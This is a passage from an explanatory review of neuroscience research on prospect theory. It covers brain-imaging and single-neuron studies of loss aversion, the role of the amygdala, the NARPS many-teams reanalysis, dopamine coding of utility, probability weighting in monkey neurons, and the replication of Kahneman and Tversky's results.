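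Participants saw no outcomes in the scanner. Earlier studies had mostly measured how the brain responds to winning and losing, or to waiting for an imminent result. Tom and colleagues wanted to isolate brain activity while people considered an offer, because the weight people give a loss when choosing can be very different from how they feel when it happens.

The median λ was 1.93 (range 0.99 to 6.75). As the possible gain grew, activity rose in the striatum, the vmPFC, the OFC and the midbrain regions containing dopamine cells, among others. As the possible loss grew, activity fell in the striatum, the vmPFC and some neighbouring areas, most of which also responded to gains. No region became significantly more active as the possible loss grew, contrary to the fear explanation.

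Most of the tosses had a positive expected value, so perhaps they gave participants too little to fear. Tom and colleagues therefore compared the worst tosses (gains of $10 to $16, losses of $17 to $20) with the best (gains of $34 to $40, losses of $5 to $8). Even at a very lenient threshold (p < 0.01, uncorrected), no point in the amygdala and only two isolated points in the insula were more active for the worst tosses. At the same threshold, large parts of the ventral striatum and vmPFC were more active for the best tosses. The scans could thus detect a difference between good and bad offers in these 16 people, but they could still have missed a response in the amygdala, which is small and whose cells may respond in opposite ways that cancel out.

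### The steeper slope for losses

The single-system explanation also requires the signal to fall faster with losses than it rises with gains. The slope was steeper for losses in 14 of the 16 participants in the parts of the striatum that responded to both gains and losses, and in 13 of the 16 in the vmPFC. If each slope were equally likely to be steeper, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

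Tom and colleagues then tested whether this pattern was related to each person's choices. They measured "neural loss aversion" by how much steeper the loss slope was than the gain slope. This measure correlated with behavioural λ in the ventral striatum on both sides, parts of the lateral and superior prefrontal cortex, and the right parietal cortex. The correlation in the ventral striatum was still significant when they left out the most extreme participant. More loss-averse people differed from less loss-averse people mainly in how sharply their brain activity fell as losses grew.

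These results fit prospect theory closely, but they are less secure than the finding that activity falls with losses. One problem is that the researchers compared slopes only in regions where the responses to gains and to losses were both significant. Gains varied twice as widely as losses, so a gain slope could reach significance when it was only about half as steep per dollar as a loss slope had to be. The selection therefore favours regions where noise has made the loss slope look steep, although it is hard to tell how much of the 14-to-2 split this explains.

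The measure of neural loss aversion is a difference between slopes, so it also depends on the overall strength of a person's signal. If the gain slope is g and the loss slope is −λg, the measure is (λ − 1)g. It equals 2 for a person with λ = 3 and g = 1, and also for a person with λ = 2 and g = 2. In the experiment, more loss-averse people responded more strongly to gains as well as losses, although the stronger gain response was in sensorimotor and superior frontal cortex, not in the striatum.

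The correlation with λ also came from a search of the whole brain in only 16 people, so its size is probably an overestimate. Some of the individual λ values are also sensitive to a few choices. A person with a λ of 6.75 who accepted exactly those tosses where the gain exceeded λ times the loss would accept only 4 of the 256.

### Framing and loss aversion

A year before Tom and colleagues, De Martino and colleagues reported amygdala activity in a different experiment on risk, which tested framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Amygdala activity was associated with choosing the sure outcome when the options were described as gains and the gamble when they were described as losses.

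An example shows why this is a separate question. A person receives $50 and must choose between keeping $20 for certain and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping everything and a 60% chance of keeping nothing. The experimenter can also describe the certain option as losing $30, and the gamble as a 60% chance of losing all $50. People tend to choose the certain option when it is described as keeping $20 and the gamble when the certain option is described as losing $30, although the possible outcomes are the same.

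With the standard exponent of 0.88 and unweighted probabilities, keeping $20 is worth 14.0 and the gamble 12.5, so prospect theory predicts that people will choose the certain option. In the loss wording, the certain option is worth −19.9λ and the gamble −18.8λ, so the theory predicts that they will gamble. The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies both values, so it does not affect which is higher. The preference changes because the value function is curved and, to a lesser extent, because of probability weighting. As Tom and colleagues also point out, an amygdala response to framing therefore does not show that fear makes people loss-averse.

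### Later scans that implicate the amygdala

Other studies did find amygdala activity with gambles that mix gains and losses. Canessa and colleagues (2013) focused on differences between people. According to *fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019), Canessa and colleagues found regions that responded to both gains and losses, as in the 2007 experiment, but also regions that responded to only one of them. *The neural dynamics of loss aversion* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the amygdala, the posterior insula and the parietal operculum (the part of the parietal lobe that covers the insula) among the emotion-related regions that imaging studies have found to respond more strongly to losses. In the study by Canessa and colleagues, people's λ was related to the loss response especially in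 the posterior insula and the parietal operculum.

An amygdala response supports the fear explanation only if it grows with the loss. Pammi, Ruiz and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion*, analysed scans of 15 students who decided on gambles in the same ranges as in 2007, but in euros. They looked for activity that rose with gains and fell more steeply with losses, and found a "neural loss aversion" network that included both the striatum and the amygdala. Because the amygdala responded like the striatum, the result fits the single-system explanation better than the fear explanation.

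Charpentier, De Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, tried to change people's emotions directly. Before each gamble, their 28 participants memorised the positions of happy, fearful or neutral faces, or of light bulbs. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers told them it was about memory. The amygdala and the ventral striatum both tracked losses more strongly than gains, and emotional faces amplified the amygdala's loss signal.

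The effect on choices was small. In the less anxious half of the participants, λ rose by about 5.5% after they saw emotional faces, whether happy or fearful. In the more anxious half, it did not change significantly. More anxious people also did not have a higher λ overall (the correlation was −0.03), though all the participants were healthy volunteers and few were very anxious. Emotion can apparently shift loss aversion a little, but these results give no sign that fear produces it.

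Much of the remaining case for the amygdala rests on two patients with damage to it, whom a later section describes.

### Single neurons and experienced losses

Electrodes in patients' brains can record activity in more detail than fMRI. In *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, Reitich-Stolero, Aberg and colleagues (2025) recorded single neurons while participants learned which of two options was better. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Avoiding Loss* (2025), a sound signaled whether participants could gain or lose points on the trial. They then chose between two shapes with different chances of gaining or losing points, and learned these chances from experience.

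In both gain and loss trials, some neurons in the amygdala and temporal cortex changed their firing before a participant decided to explore, that is, to try an alternative instead of relying on what they had learned. But participants explored more when trying to avoid losses, and on those trials the firing of amygdala neurons fluctuated more at random. Reitich-Stolero and colleagues conclude that this noise contributes to the extra exploration.

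A companion paper, *Aversive generalization in human amygdala neurons* (2025), examined how people generalise from a loss. Participants first learned that certain tones predicted gains or losses. They then heard these tones mixed with new ones, when the loss tone no longer led to losses. They treated a wider range of new tones as familiar when the tones resembled the loss tone. Amygdala neurons also responded more to these tones, and their activity predicted participants' later choices on individual loss trials.

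The two papers are less closely connected with λ than the Weizmann Institute suggests. It presents them as uncovering brain mechanisms that give losses more weight than gains, but in neither task did participants weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, as they do in a coin toss. Loss aversion alone would even predict less exploration in loss trials. If losses count twice as much as gains, the difference in value between the two shapes is twice as large in loss trials. Under the usual choice rule, a person who picked the better shape 73% of the time in gain trials would then pick it 88% of the time in loss trials.

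The recordings show that amygdala neurons take part when people experience losses and learn from them. This is compatible with the 2007 study by Tom and colleagues, which found no amygdala response. They suggested that the amygdala might respond when an outcome is worse than expected, which could not happen in their scanner because participants saw no outcomes there.

### How the range of gambles changes λ

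The early studies also used different gambles. Tom and colleagues made the possible gains twice as large as the possible losses because they expected a λ of about 2 and wanted most participants to see tosses that ranged from very attractive to very unattractive. Canessa and colleagues used the same range for gains as for losses, as did the study of patients with amygdala damage.

The choice of range can affect λ itself. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found that people's willingness to accept mixed gambles depends on the gains and losses they have experienced in the experiment. Imagine a person with no loss aversion who judges every amount by its position among the amounts on offer. In the 2007 grid, a gain G is (G − 10)/30 of the way up its range, and a loss L is (L − 5)/15 of the way up its own. The person accepts if

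(G − 10)/30 > (L − 5)/15

which simplifies to G > 2L. A researcher who fitted the usual model to these choices would find a λ of 2. If gains and losses both ran from $5 to $20, the same person would accept whenever G > L and have a λ of 1. The median of 1.93 in the 2007 experiment could therefore come from people who count losses double, from people who adjust to the amounts on offer, or from a mixture.

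The same ambiguity applies to brain activity. If a region's activity adapts so that its full response covers $30 of gain but only $15 of loss, its slope per dollar will be twice as steep for losses, which would look the same as neural loss aversion.

Range is unlikely to explain all of it, since people can also be loss-averse when the ranges are equal. Nie and colleagues used gains and losses from 10 to 80 yuan and found an average λ of 1.73 with a standard prospect-theory model. Recent events seem to matter as well. In an experiment by Pammi and colleagues, participants were more loss-averse after a drop in their funds if they believed their own decisions had caused it. But the session that encouraged this belief always came first, so the order may have contributed.

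### Seventy analyses of one experiment

The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, or NARPS, repeated the experiment with both kinds of gambles. The researchers scanned people in Tel Aviv and published usable data from 108 of them. Half were in the "equal indifference" group, which saw gains of 10 to 40 shekels and losses of 5 to 20, like the participants in 2007. The other half were in the "equal range" group, which saw gains and losses of 5 to 20 shekels. Each participant accepted or rejected 256 tosses. At the end, one toss was chosen at random and played for real money if the participant had accepted it.

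For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave the scans to 70 teams, 69 of which had published fMRI research. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with their usual methods and answer yes or no to each. No two teams analysed the data the same way. The table gives the share of teams that answered yes to each of the first eight hypotheses.

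| Hypothesis | Equal indifference | Equal range |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with gains | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with gains | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| vmPFC activity falls with losses | 84.3% | 32.9% |
| Amygdala activity rises with losses | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The ninth hypothesis was that amygdala activity rises more with losses in the equal-range group than in the other group. Here too, 4 of the 70 teams (5.7%) answered yes.

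The amygdala results count against the fear explanation, at least if it predicts a response strong enough for fMRI to detect. The response was missing in both groups, so the range of gambles is also less likely to explain why the earlier studies disagreed. The results for the single-system explanation are mixed. When teams analysed the gambles used in 2007, most found that vmPFC activity falls with losses. But only about a third found that it rises with gains, and fewer than a quarter found that rise in the ventral striatum, although the group was more than three times as large as the original sample.

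### Why similar maps led to different answers

Before deciding what was significant, each team had a map with a statistic for every point in the brain. Many of these maps were similar, with an average correlation between teams of 0.44 to 0.85 within the main cluster, depending on the hypothesis. After the teams applied their thresholds, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found a median overlap of at most 6% among the points that at least one team had marked as active. The first hypothesis was that vmPFC activity rises with gains in the equal-indifference group. Even within its main cluster, where the maps were similar, 38% of teams answered yes and the rest answered no.

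Two maps can correlate perfectly even when only one has a peak above the threshold. If one team's statistics are all 20% lower than another's, a peak of 3.5 in one map is 2.8 in the other, and only the first passes a threshold of 3.1. Each team also had to decide for itself where a region such as the vmPFC begins and ends.

When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and the same regional boundaries to every team's map, the results still varied about as much, so differences in the final step were not the only cause. Teams with smoother maps, in which neighbouring points have more similar values, were more likely to answer yes. This smoothness came partly from deliberate blurring and partly from other steps, such as the correction for head movement. Some teams also made mistakes in their models. Seven teams' maps for gains in the equal-indifference group were roughly the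 reverse of the majority's, and four of these teams had not properly separated the effect of the gain's size from the brain's general response to seeing a toss.

The researchers then combined the maps, accounting for the fact that they all came from the same scans. This analysis supported four of the nine hypotheses: vmPFC activity falls as potential losses increase in both groups, and activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum rises as potential gains increase in the equal-range group. It did not confirm either gain effect in the group that saw the 2007 gambles, or any of the amygdala hypotheses. Combining the maps reduces the influence of each team's choices, but the evidence still comes from only 54 people in each group.

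Researchers had expected far more teams to answer yes. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues set up two markets, one for team members and one for outsiders, in which researchers could bet on the share of teams that would answer yes to each hypothesis. Each of the 148 active traders received tokens worth $50. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, the final prices corresponded to predictions of 60% among team members and 69% among outsiders, while the actual average was 28%. Team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly by the share of teams answering yes. The outsiders' lowest prediction for any hypothesis was 48%.

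NARPS did not retest the two results from 2007 that bear most directly on loss aversion. None of its nine hypotheses was about whether the signal falls more steeply with losses than it rises with gains, or whether that difference is related to a person's λ.

The share of teams that answer yes is a poor substitute for comparing the slopes themselves, so the 84.3% for losses and 37.1% for gains in the vmPFC are weak evidence of a steeper loss slope. In the group with those results, gains varied twice as widely as losses, so a region that responded twice as strongly to each dollar lost as to each dollar gained should show both effects equally clearly. In the equal-range group, the same region should show the loss effect twice as strongly, yet only 32.9% of teams found it, against 21.4% for gains. The meaning of the loss effect in the vmPFC is also in some doubt, since Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues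 found in most of the same scans that activity there followed certainty more closely than value.

### Stronger or longer loss signals

If the fMRI signal does change more with losses than with gains, neurons may be responding to losses more strongly or for longer. fMRI can't separate the two well because it measures a slow blood response. Nie and colleagues used MEG to separate them in 26 students. Each trial showed a sure amount between −20 and +20 yuan, followed by a series of coin tosses, usually seven, each on the screen for one second. The participant then chose between the sure amount and the last toss. The series could end at any moment, so participants had to consider every toss. Most tosses required no response, which kept brain activity from button presses largely out of the recordings.

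The analysis assumed that similar amounts should produce similar brain activity. If the brain encodes the size of a loss, the sensor pattern for a loss of 10 yuan should be closer to the pattern for 20 than to the pattern for 80. Nie and colleagues checked at each moment how well the differences between patterns matched the differences between amounts. They detected the size of gains between 313 and 1,758 milliseconds after a toss appeared, and the size of losses between 133 and 1,695 milliseconds. The difference in timing between gains and losses was not significant.

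The researchers then split the participants into a more loss-averse half, with an average λ of 3.06, and a less loss-averse half, with an average of 0.96. Gains produced similar signals in both halves. The loss signal was stronger in the more loss-averse half, but only from 984 to 2,125 milliseconds, mostly after the toss had left the screen. It also ended 813 milliseconds later than in the other half. Across all 26 people, λ had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the strength of the loss signal between 500 and 2,000 milliseconds.

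This agrees with the 2007 finding that loss-averse people differ mainly in how their brains respond to losses. Gains and losses covered equal ranges this time, so the wider range of gains in the 2007 experiment cannot explain the difference. The exact times are uncertain because each half had only 13 people. The analysis also combined sensors from the whole head and measured how distinctly the brain encodes different losses, not whether activity rises or falls, so it cannot distinguish between the fear and single-system explanations.

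Nie and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which gains and losses on the screen compete for attention and losses tend to get more of it. They compared two models of the choices, each with three free parameters. The prospect-theory model applied the same λ to all losses, including sure ones. The competition model had one slope for sure amounts, whether positive or negative, and separate slopes for the gain and the loss in a toss. The competition model predicted choices better than the prospect-theory model for 19 of the 26 participants and equally well for 4. Its average λ, the loss slope divided by the gain slope, was 1.36, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.82, so participants were no longer clearly loss averse on average.

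The experiment neither measured nor controlled attention, so the better fit does not establish that attention is the cause. People may treat sure amounts differently because the amounts are certain, or because they saw them several seconds before the toss. The late loss signal might also be a result of loss aversion, if people dwell on the possible loss after rejecting the toss. Nie and colleagues suggest testing the explanation more directly by drawing a loss-averse person's attention to the gains. If attention is the cause, that person should then seek gains instead.

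## Probability weighting and utility in neurons and brain scans

Researchers have also looked in the brain for prospect theory's weighting function, w(p). With the standard γ of 0.61, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance has a weight of 0.91. If a brain region represents these weights, its response to a prize of fixed size should rise steeply just above 0%, slowly through the middle, and steeply again just before 100%. The curve should also bend more in people whose choices depart further from the stated probabilities.

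Away from its two ends, the weighting curve is hard to tell from a straight line. From 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, the weights correlate with the probabilities at 0.99. Because a regression estimates its own constant and slope, the weights and the probabilities would fit almost equally well. An experiment therefore needs many gambles with probabilities near 0% and 100% to detect the bend.

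A response to probability may also curve because neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so activity levels off as value rises. The experimenter can check for this by varying prize size separately, since levelling off should curve the response to size as well.

Risk is another possible cause. As *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* explains, the expected reward rises in a straight line with probability, but its variance is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%. For a reward of one unit, the variance is p(1 − p). The activity of a region that responded to both would follow p + k·p(1 − p), where k is the strength of the response to variance. If k is 0.8, the result is 0.17 at 10%, 0.70 at 50% and 0.97 at 90%. This curve is above the true probability at every point between 0% and 100%, whereas the human weighting curve is above it for small probabilities and below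 it for large ones. A response to risk can therefore resemble some weighting curves, but not the usual human one.

### Brain scans of probability

In *Neural Response to Reward Anticipation under Risk Is Nonlinear in Probabilities*, Hsu, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) scanned people while they evaluated gambles for money. Activity in the striatum varied nonlinearly with probability, in the pattern prospect theory predicts. It also correlated with how nonlinear each person's decisions were. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the distortion of probability is already present when the brain encodes a reward. The correlation between people is less secure than the first result, because measures of this kind are often unreliable.

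Other scans gave conflicting results for the striatum. In *Distributed Neural Representation of Expected Value* (Knutson, Taylor and colleagues, 2005), participants anticipated gains and losses that varied in size and probability. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with the size of the reward but did not differ with its probability, while part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded to probability. *From uncertainty to reward* likewise reports that the ventral striatum responded to larger rewards and no part of the reward network responded significantly to more probable ones. In two studies from 2006, striatal activity peaked at intermediate probabilities, as a response to risk would.

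Tobler and colleagues (2008) scanned 16 people who saw signals of possible rewards without having to choose. According to *Neural Representation of Reward Probability* (Kool, Getz and Botvinick, 2013), the response to probability was curved in two regions of the prefrontal cortex, with a different curve in each, but essentially linear in the striatum. Abler and colleagues had also found a linear response in the ventral striatum. Tobler and colleagues proposed that the striatum registers the true probability and the prefrontal cortex a distorted one. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the result of Hsu and colleagues.

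The curve also appears for outcomes other than money. In *Nonlinear neurobiological probability weighting functions for aversive outcomes*, Berns, Capra and colleagues described each lottery by the voltage of an electric shock and the chance of receiving it, and found brain responses consistent with nonlinear weighting. Together, the scans make it likely that some human brain activity responds nonlinearly to probability. The studies differ on where in the brain this happens, but such differences can easily arise when the two candidate regressors have a correlation of 0.99 over most of the range.

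### Reward prediction errors

Researchers can also look for the weighting curve in the prediction errors that Schultz and colleagues found in dopamine neurons. Suppose a signal means a 10% chance of 1 ml of juice. The expected reward is 0.1 ml, so the error is +0.9 ml when the juice arrives and −0.1 ml when it does not. An animal that gave the 10% chance a weight of 0.19 would have errors of +0.81 ml and −0.19 ml. The size of the response to an outcome can therefore show how probable the outcome seemed to the animal beforehand.

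The example also shows a difficulty for prospect theory, because long experience should remove the overweighting unless the animal learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones. With an expectation of 0.19, the average error is 0.1 × 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.19, or −0.09. Learning at the same rate from both kinds of surprise will lower the expectation until the average error is zero, at 0.1. A weighting curve that persists after training would have to come from a later step, when the animal values the option or chooses.

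Kool and colleagues tested whether a different bias, the illusion of control, shows up in prediction errors in the striatum. On each trial, participants chose one of three wheels of fortune with identical chances of winning. On half the trials, the computer overruled them and assigned another wheel. A group of 14 people were more confident of winning when their own choice stood, and the difference was equivalent to a rise of 4.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Another 29 people did the task in a scanner without rating their confidence, and the researchers analysed data from 27 of them.

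Activity in the ventral striatum fit the pattern expected of a prediction error. It was higher after wins than after losses, and lower at the outcome when the chance of winning had been higher (t = −6.03). Whether participants had chosen the wheel themselves made no difference. Kool and colleagues conclude that some representations of probability in the brain are unaffected by distortions that appear in behaviour.

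That may be so, but the expected effect was small. The chances of winning ranged from about 20% to 80%, so the 4.6-point bias was less than a tenth of the range. If the people in the scanner had the same bias, and the noise was similar in both comparisons, the expected t value would have been only about 0.6. The illusion also shifts all probabilities in one direction, whereas w(p) raises small ones and lowers large ones.

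### Utility in dopamine neurons

Recordings from dopamine neurons provide a more direct measurement. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, the neurons' responses grow with the size and probability of a reward and shrink with delay and bitter tastes. But these findings don't show whether the responses track the amount of juice or its value to the animal. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) tested this by first measuring two monkeys' utility curves from their choices.

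Each monkey chose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. The researchers varied the guaranteed amount until the monkey chose each option equally often. On one day, 0.76 ml was worth as much as an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. An even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml then gave the amount with a utility of 0.25, an even chance of 0.76 or 1.2 ml gave the amount with a utility of 0.75, and so on. The resulting utility curves predicted the monkeys' choices for 12 new gambles.

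In both monkeys, the utility curve grew steeper over small amounts of juice, was straight over medium amounts and flattened over large ones. Its slope is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice. Stauffer and colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without choosing.

| Gamble (equal chances) | Expected amount | Surprise at the larger amount | Slope of the utility curve | Dopamine response (effect size) |
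|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | +0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | +0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | +0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The surprise was the same size in millilitres each time, but the response was about twice as large where the utility curve was steep. When each neuron was tested separately, the difference was significant in 27 of the 83, compared with about four expected by chance. The average response to bad surprises did not significantly follow marginal utility. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this is because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate cannot fall much further.

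This is good evidence that dopamine neurons respond to utility differences, at least for gains. It does not favour prospect theory over expected utility theory, because the method comes from expected utility theory. The method also assumes that the monkey weights an even chance as one half. Under that assumption, 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5, which is below a straight line because 0.76 ml is 60% of the way from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. If the monkey instead weighted an even chance of the larger amount at 0.7, the utility of 0.76 ml would be 0.7, which is above the line. An error in the weights would therefore change the shape of the utility curve that the researchers compared with the neurons' responses.

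Prospect theory predicts a utility curve that steepens up to a reference point and then flattens, with amounts below that point counting as losses. The monkeys might have treated the middle of the range as their reference point. But when Stauffer and colleagues measured utility again between 0 and 0.5 ml, they found only the steepening part, so the reference point did not simply move to the middle of the new range.

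The reference point for the neurons themselves does change with the gamble. For a monkey, 0.4 ml of juice from the smallest gamble is a good surprise, but 0.5 ml from the middle gamble is a bad one. Wu and Glimcher connect this with a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people measure gains and losses from what they expect rather than from what they have. They propose testing the two kinds of reference point by changing an animal's possessions and its expectations separately.

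Some neurons also seem to track possessions. In *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory*, Yang, Li and Stuphorn (2022) had macaques gamble for tokens, which, unlike juice, an experimenter can take away. Some neurons in the anterior insula encoded how many tokens the monkey currently had. Signals of an option's value were more sensitive to changes in losses than in gains, which resembles loss aversion.

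### Prospect theory fitted to single neurons

Stauffer and colleagues used gambles with probabilities of one half for the dopamine recordings. Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, varied both the probability and the size of the reward. Their two monkeys, SUN and FU, saw pie charts in which green segments showed the amount of juice, from 0.1 to 1.0 ml, and blue segments showed the chance of getting it, from 10% to 100%. The monkeys saw all 100 combinations and made 44,883 and 19,292 choices between pairs of charts. In separate blocks, they looked at one chart at a time without choosing, while the researchers recorded 686 neurons in four regions.

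The researchers fitted the choices and the firing rates with the same value, w(p)·m^α, where m is the amount of juice. Their weighting function has two parameters:

w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ)

A γ below 1 gives the usual human curve, and a γ above 1 gives an S-shaped one, which underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones. A δ below 1 raises all the weights. The model for each neuron's firing rate was b + g·w(p)·m^α, where b is a baseline and g is the strength of the response.

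Imaizumi and colleagues kept the 164 neurons whose firing rose with both the probability and size of the reward or fell with both. In the dorsal striatum, the ventral striatum and the central OFC, prospect theory described this activity better than expected value or expected utility, even after a penalty for its additional parameters. In the medial OFC, no model was clearly best. The researchers suggest that neurons there may signal expected value, but only 17 neurons in that region qualified, 15 of them from monkey SUN.

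The statistical support is weaker than one would expect from the number of neurons. The researchers divided each viewing period into four overlapping time windows and counted a neuron once for every window in which it qualified. The tests for the first three regions therefore treat 272 measurements from 147 neurons as independent. For each neuron, the researchers also estimated five parameters from about 100 to 120 trials, in which each chart usually appeared only once.

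Imaizumi and colleagues then sorted the 272 measurements into five groups, putting those with similar parameters together. The table gives the weights implied by the average parameters of the three largest groups, beside the weights from the monkeys' choices and from Tversky and Kahneman's students.

| Source of the weights | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' choices | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
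| SUN's choices | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| FU's choices | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Largest group of neurons (48%) | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Second group (29%) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Third group (9%) | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| All five groups pooled | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Unlike the students, the monkeys overweighted almost every probability. Their neurons' firing rates fit a product of a curved weight and a curved utility, which supports prospect theory in a broad sense, but not the particular curve that Tversky and Kahneman found. A liking for risk could also explain the monkeys' weights, since the formula given earlier, with k = 0.8, produces almost the same numbers. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* describes recordings of risk signals in macaques, so this is a real possibility, but Imaizumi and colleagues did not fit a model with a separate term for risk.

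The monkeys' choices also can't separate probability weights from utility without an assumed rule for turning differences in value into choice probabilities. Each chart offered an amount m with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the model gives it a value of w(p)·m^α. Taking the square root of all these values leaves their order unchanged, so a monkey with flatter curves for both probability and amount would prefer the same option in every pair. The estimates of α and δ therefore depend on the assumed rule. Imaizumi and colleagues call both monkeys risk-averse because α was below 1 (0.80 for SUN and 0.52 for FU). By the fitted formula, however, SUN would value an even chance of 1 ml as highly as a certain 0.66 ml, which is risk-seeking.

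### Single neurons and the pooled population

None of the three large groups of neurons closely matches the monkeys' choices. The second group comes closest, and its neurons mostly fired less as the probability and size of the reward increased. The largest group gives almost no weight to a 10% chance, although both monkeys clearly took such chances into account.

Imaizumi and colleagues built a simple network to test whether the neurons could together produce the monkeys' choices. For each of two options, it adds the signals of the groups that mostly fire more for better lotteries and subtracts those of the groups that mostly fire less, then compares the totals. In 40,000 simulated choices, the network behaved much like the monkeys, with an α of 0.49, a δ of 0.50 and a γ of 1.67. The monkeys' γ was 1.43 for SUN and 1.12 for FU, so the network's curve bends somewhat more than either animal's.

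The summed activity of a group of neurons can follow the human probability weighting curve even if each neuron follows a much simpler rule. For example, one neuron might fire equally for any chance above zero, another in proportion to the probability, and a third only for certainty. If they contribute 0.125, 0.61 and 0.265 of the total, their sum stays within 0.04 of the human curve for probabilities from 10% to 90% and reaches 1 at certainty. An fMRI signal averages over a great many neurons, so it could show the full curve in this case.

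But the network's result depends on the assumptions that later stages of the brain add the signals linearly, reverse the sign of the neurons that fire less for better lotteries, and read the signals the same way during a choice as during passive viewing. If those stages used only the largest group of neurons, the animal would ignore 10% chances. Imaizumi and colleagues did not record neurons during choices, so they could not check these assumptions. They also combined neurons from two animals, and note that one of them, SUN, contributed more.

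Tsutsui, Grabenhorst and colleagues (2016), in *A dynamic code for economic object valuation in prefrontal cortex neurons*, found a similar difference between individual neurons and populations in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys foraging for rewards. Individual neurons signalled the value of particular objects. By decoding many unselected neurons together, the researchers also recovered motivational and decision variables that were less prominent in individual neurons. This decoding shows that the population contains the information, but not that the rest of the brain decodes it in the same way.

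### Described and experienced probabilities

People tend to overweight rare outcomes when they read the probabilities and underweight them when they learn the probabilities by sampling, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap. Sampling error may explain part of this gap. Someone who draws ten times from an option with a 5% chance of a prize has about a 60% chance of never seeing the prize, and would then have little reason to expect it.

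Sampling error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu and Glimcher describe an experiment from 2009 in which people practised hitting targets on a touchscreen within 0.7 seconds. Because fast movements are imprecise, the size of a target determined the chance of hitting it. The researchers measured each person's accuracy and converted ordinary lotteries into targets with the same probabilities and prizes. Participants then chose between targets without having to hit them. They violated expected utility theory as often as they did with ordinary lotteries, but in a different pattern, underweighting small probabilities and overweighting moderate and large ones. The largest group of monkey neurons showed the same S-shape.

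Brain scans give conflicting evidence on whether the same regions track stated probabilities and those learned from experience. Wu and colleagues (2011) found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the probability weight for both ordinary lotteries and targets, but did not follow target size when participants only judged how big the targets were. FitzGerald and colleagues (2010) offered people a choice between a lottery with a stated probability and one they had learned by sampling. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex tracked the value of the learned lottery, while activity in the ventral putamen, part of the striatum, tracked the value of the stated one.

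The gap limits what we can infer from monkey recordings about people who read probabilities from a screen. Although Imaizumi and colleagues' pie charts resemble descriptions, the monkeys learned what the segments meant from the juice that followed, over ten months of practice. Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys had more than 10,000 trials with each gamble. The pie charts also showed no probabilities below 10%, where people's overweighting is proportionally largest. The weighting curve varies even among macaque studies. Some researchers report the human shape, some an S-shape, and others, like Imaizumi and colleagues, weights that are too high at almost every probability.

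## Rival accounts of the same choices

The probability weighting curve has one shape when people read probabilities and another when they learn them through practice. It may therefore be a by-product of a more basic mechanism, such as the way the brain handles numbers, and the same could be true of prospect theory's other terms. Researchers have proposed several such mechanisms, all of which have to explain the choices that prospect theory describes. The evidence for some of those choices is much stronger than for others.

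### How well prospect theory has held up

Ruggeri et al. (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. With all countries combined, 16 of the 17 questions gave the same result as in 1979, and so did 12 of the 13 comparisons between pairs of questions. However, 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than the originals.

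The least reliable result was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, while the other five effects replicated in every country. One comparison showed it in only 16% of countries, but participants in that comparison were almost evenly split over the gamble for gains, so they had no clear preference to reverse.

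Ruggeri et al. report that prospect theory can account for 91% of people's pairs of answers and expected utility theory for about 44%. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because prospect theory allows three of the four possible pairs of answers in each comparison, so random answers would fit it 75% of the time. The departures from expected utility theory are better evidence for prospect theory, because 47% of the pairs departed in the direction that prospect theory predicts and only 9% in the opposite direction. Random answers would make these two figures equal.

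These are patterns in groups, and few individuals show all of them. Ruggeri et al. discuss another replication, by Millroth and colleagues, in which no participant made all nine of the choices that are consistent with prospect theory but not with expected utility theory. The most common number was two, compared with five in Ruggeri et al.'s own data.

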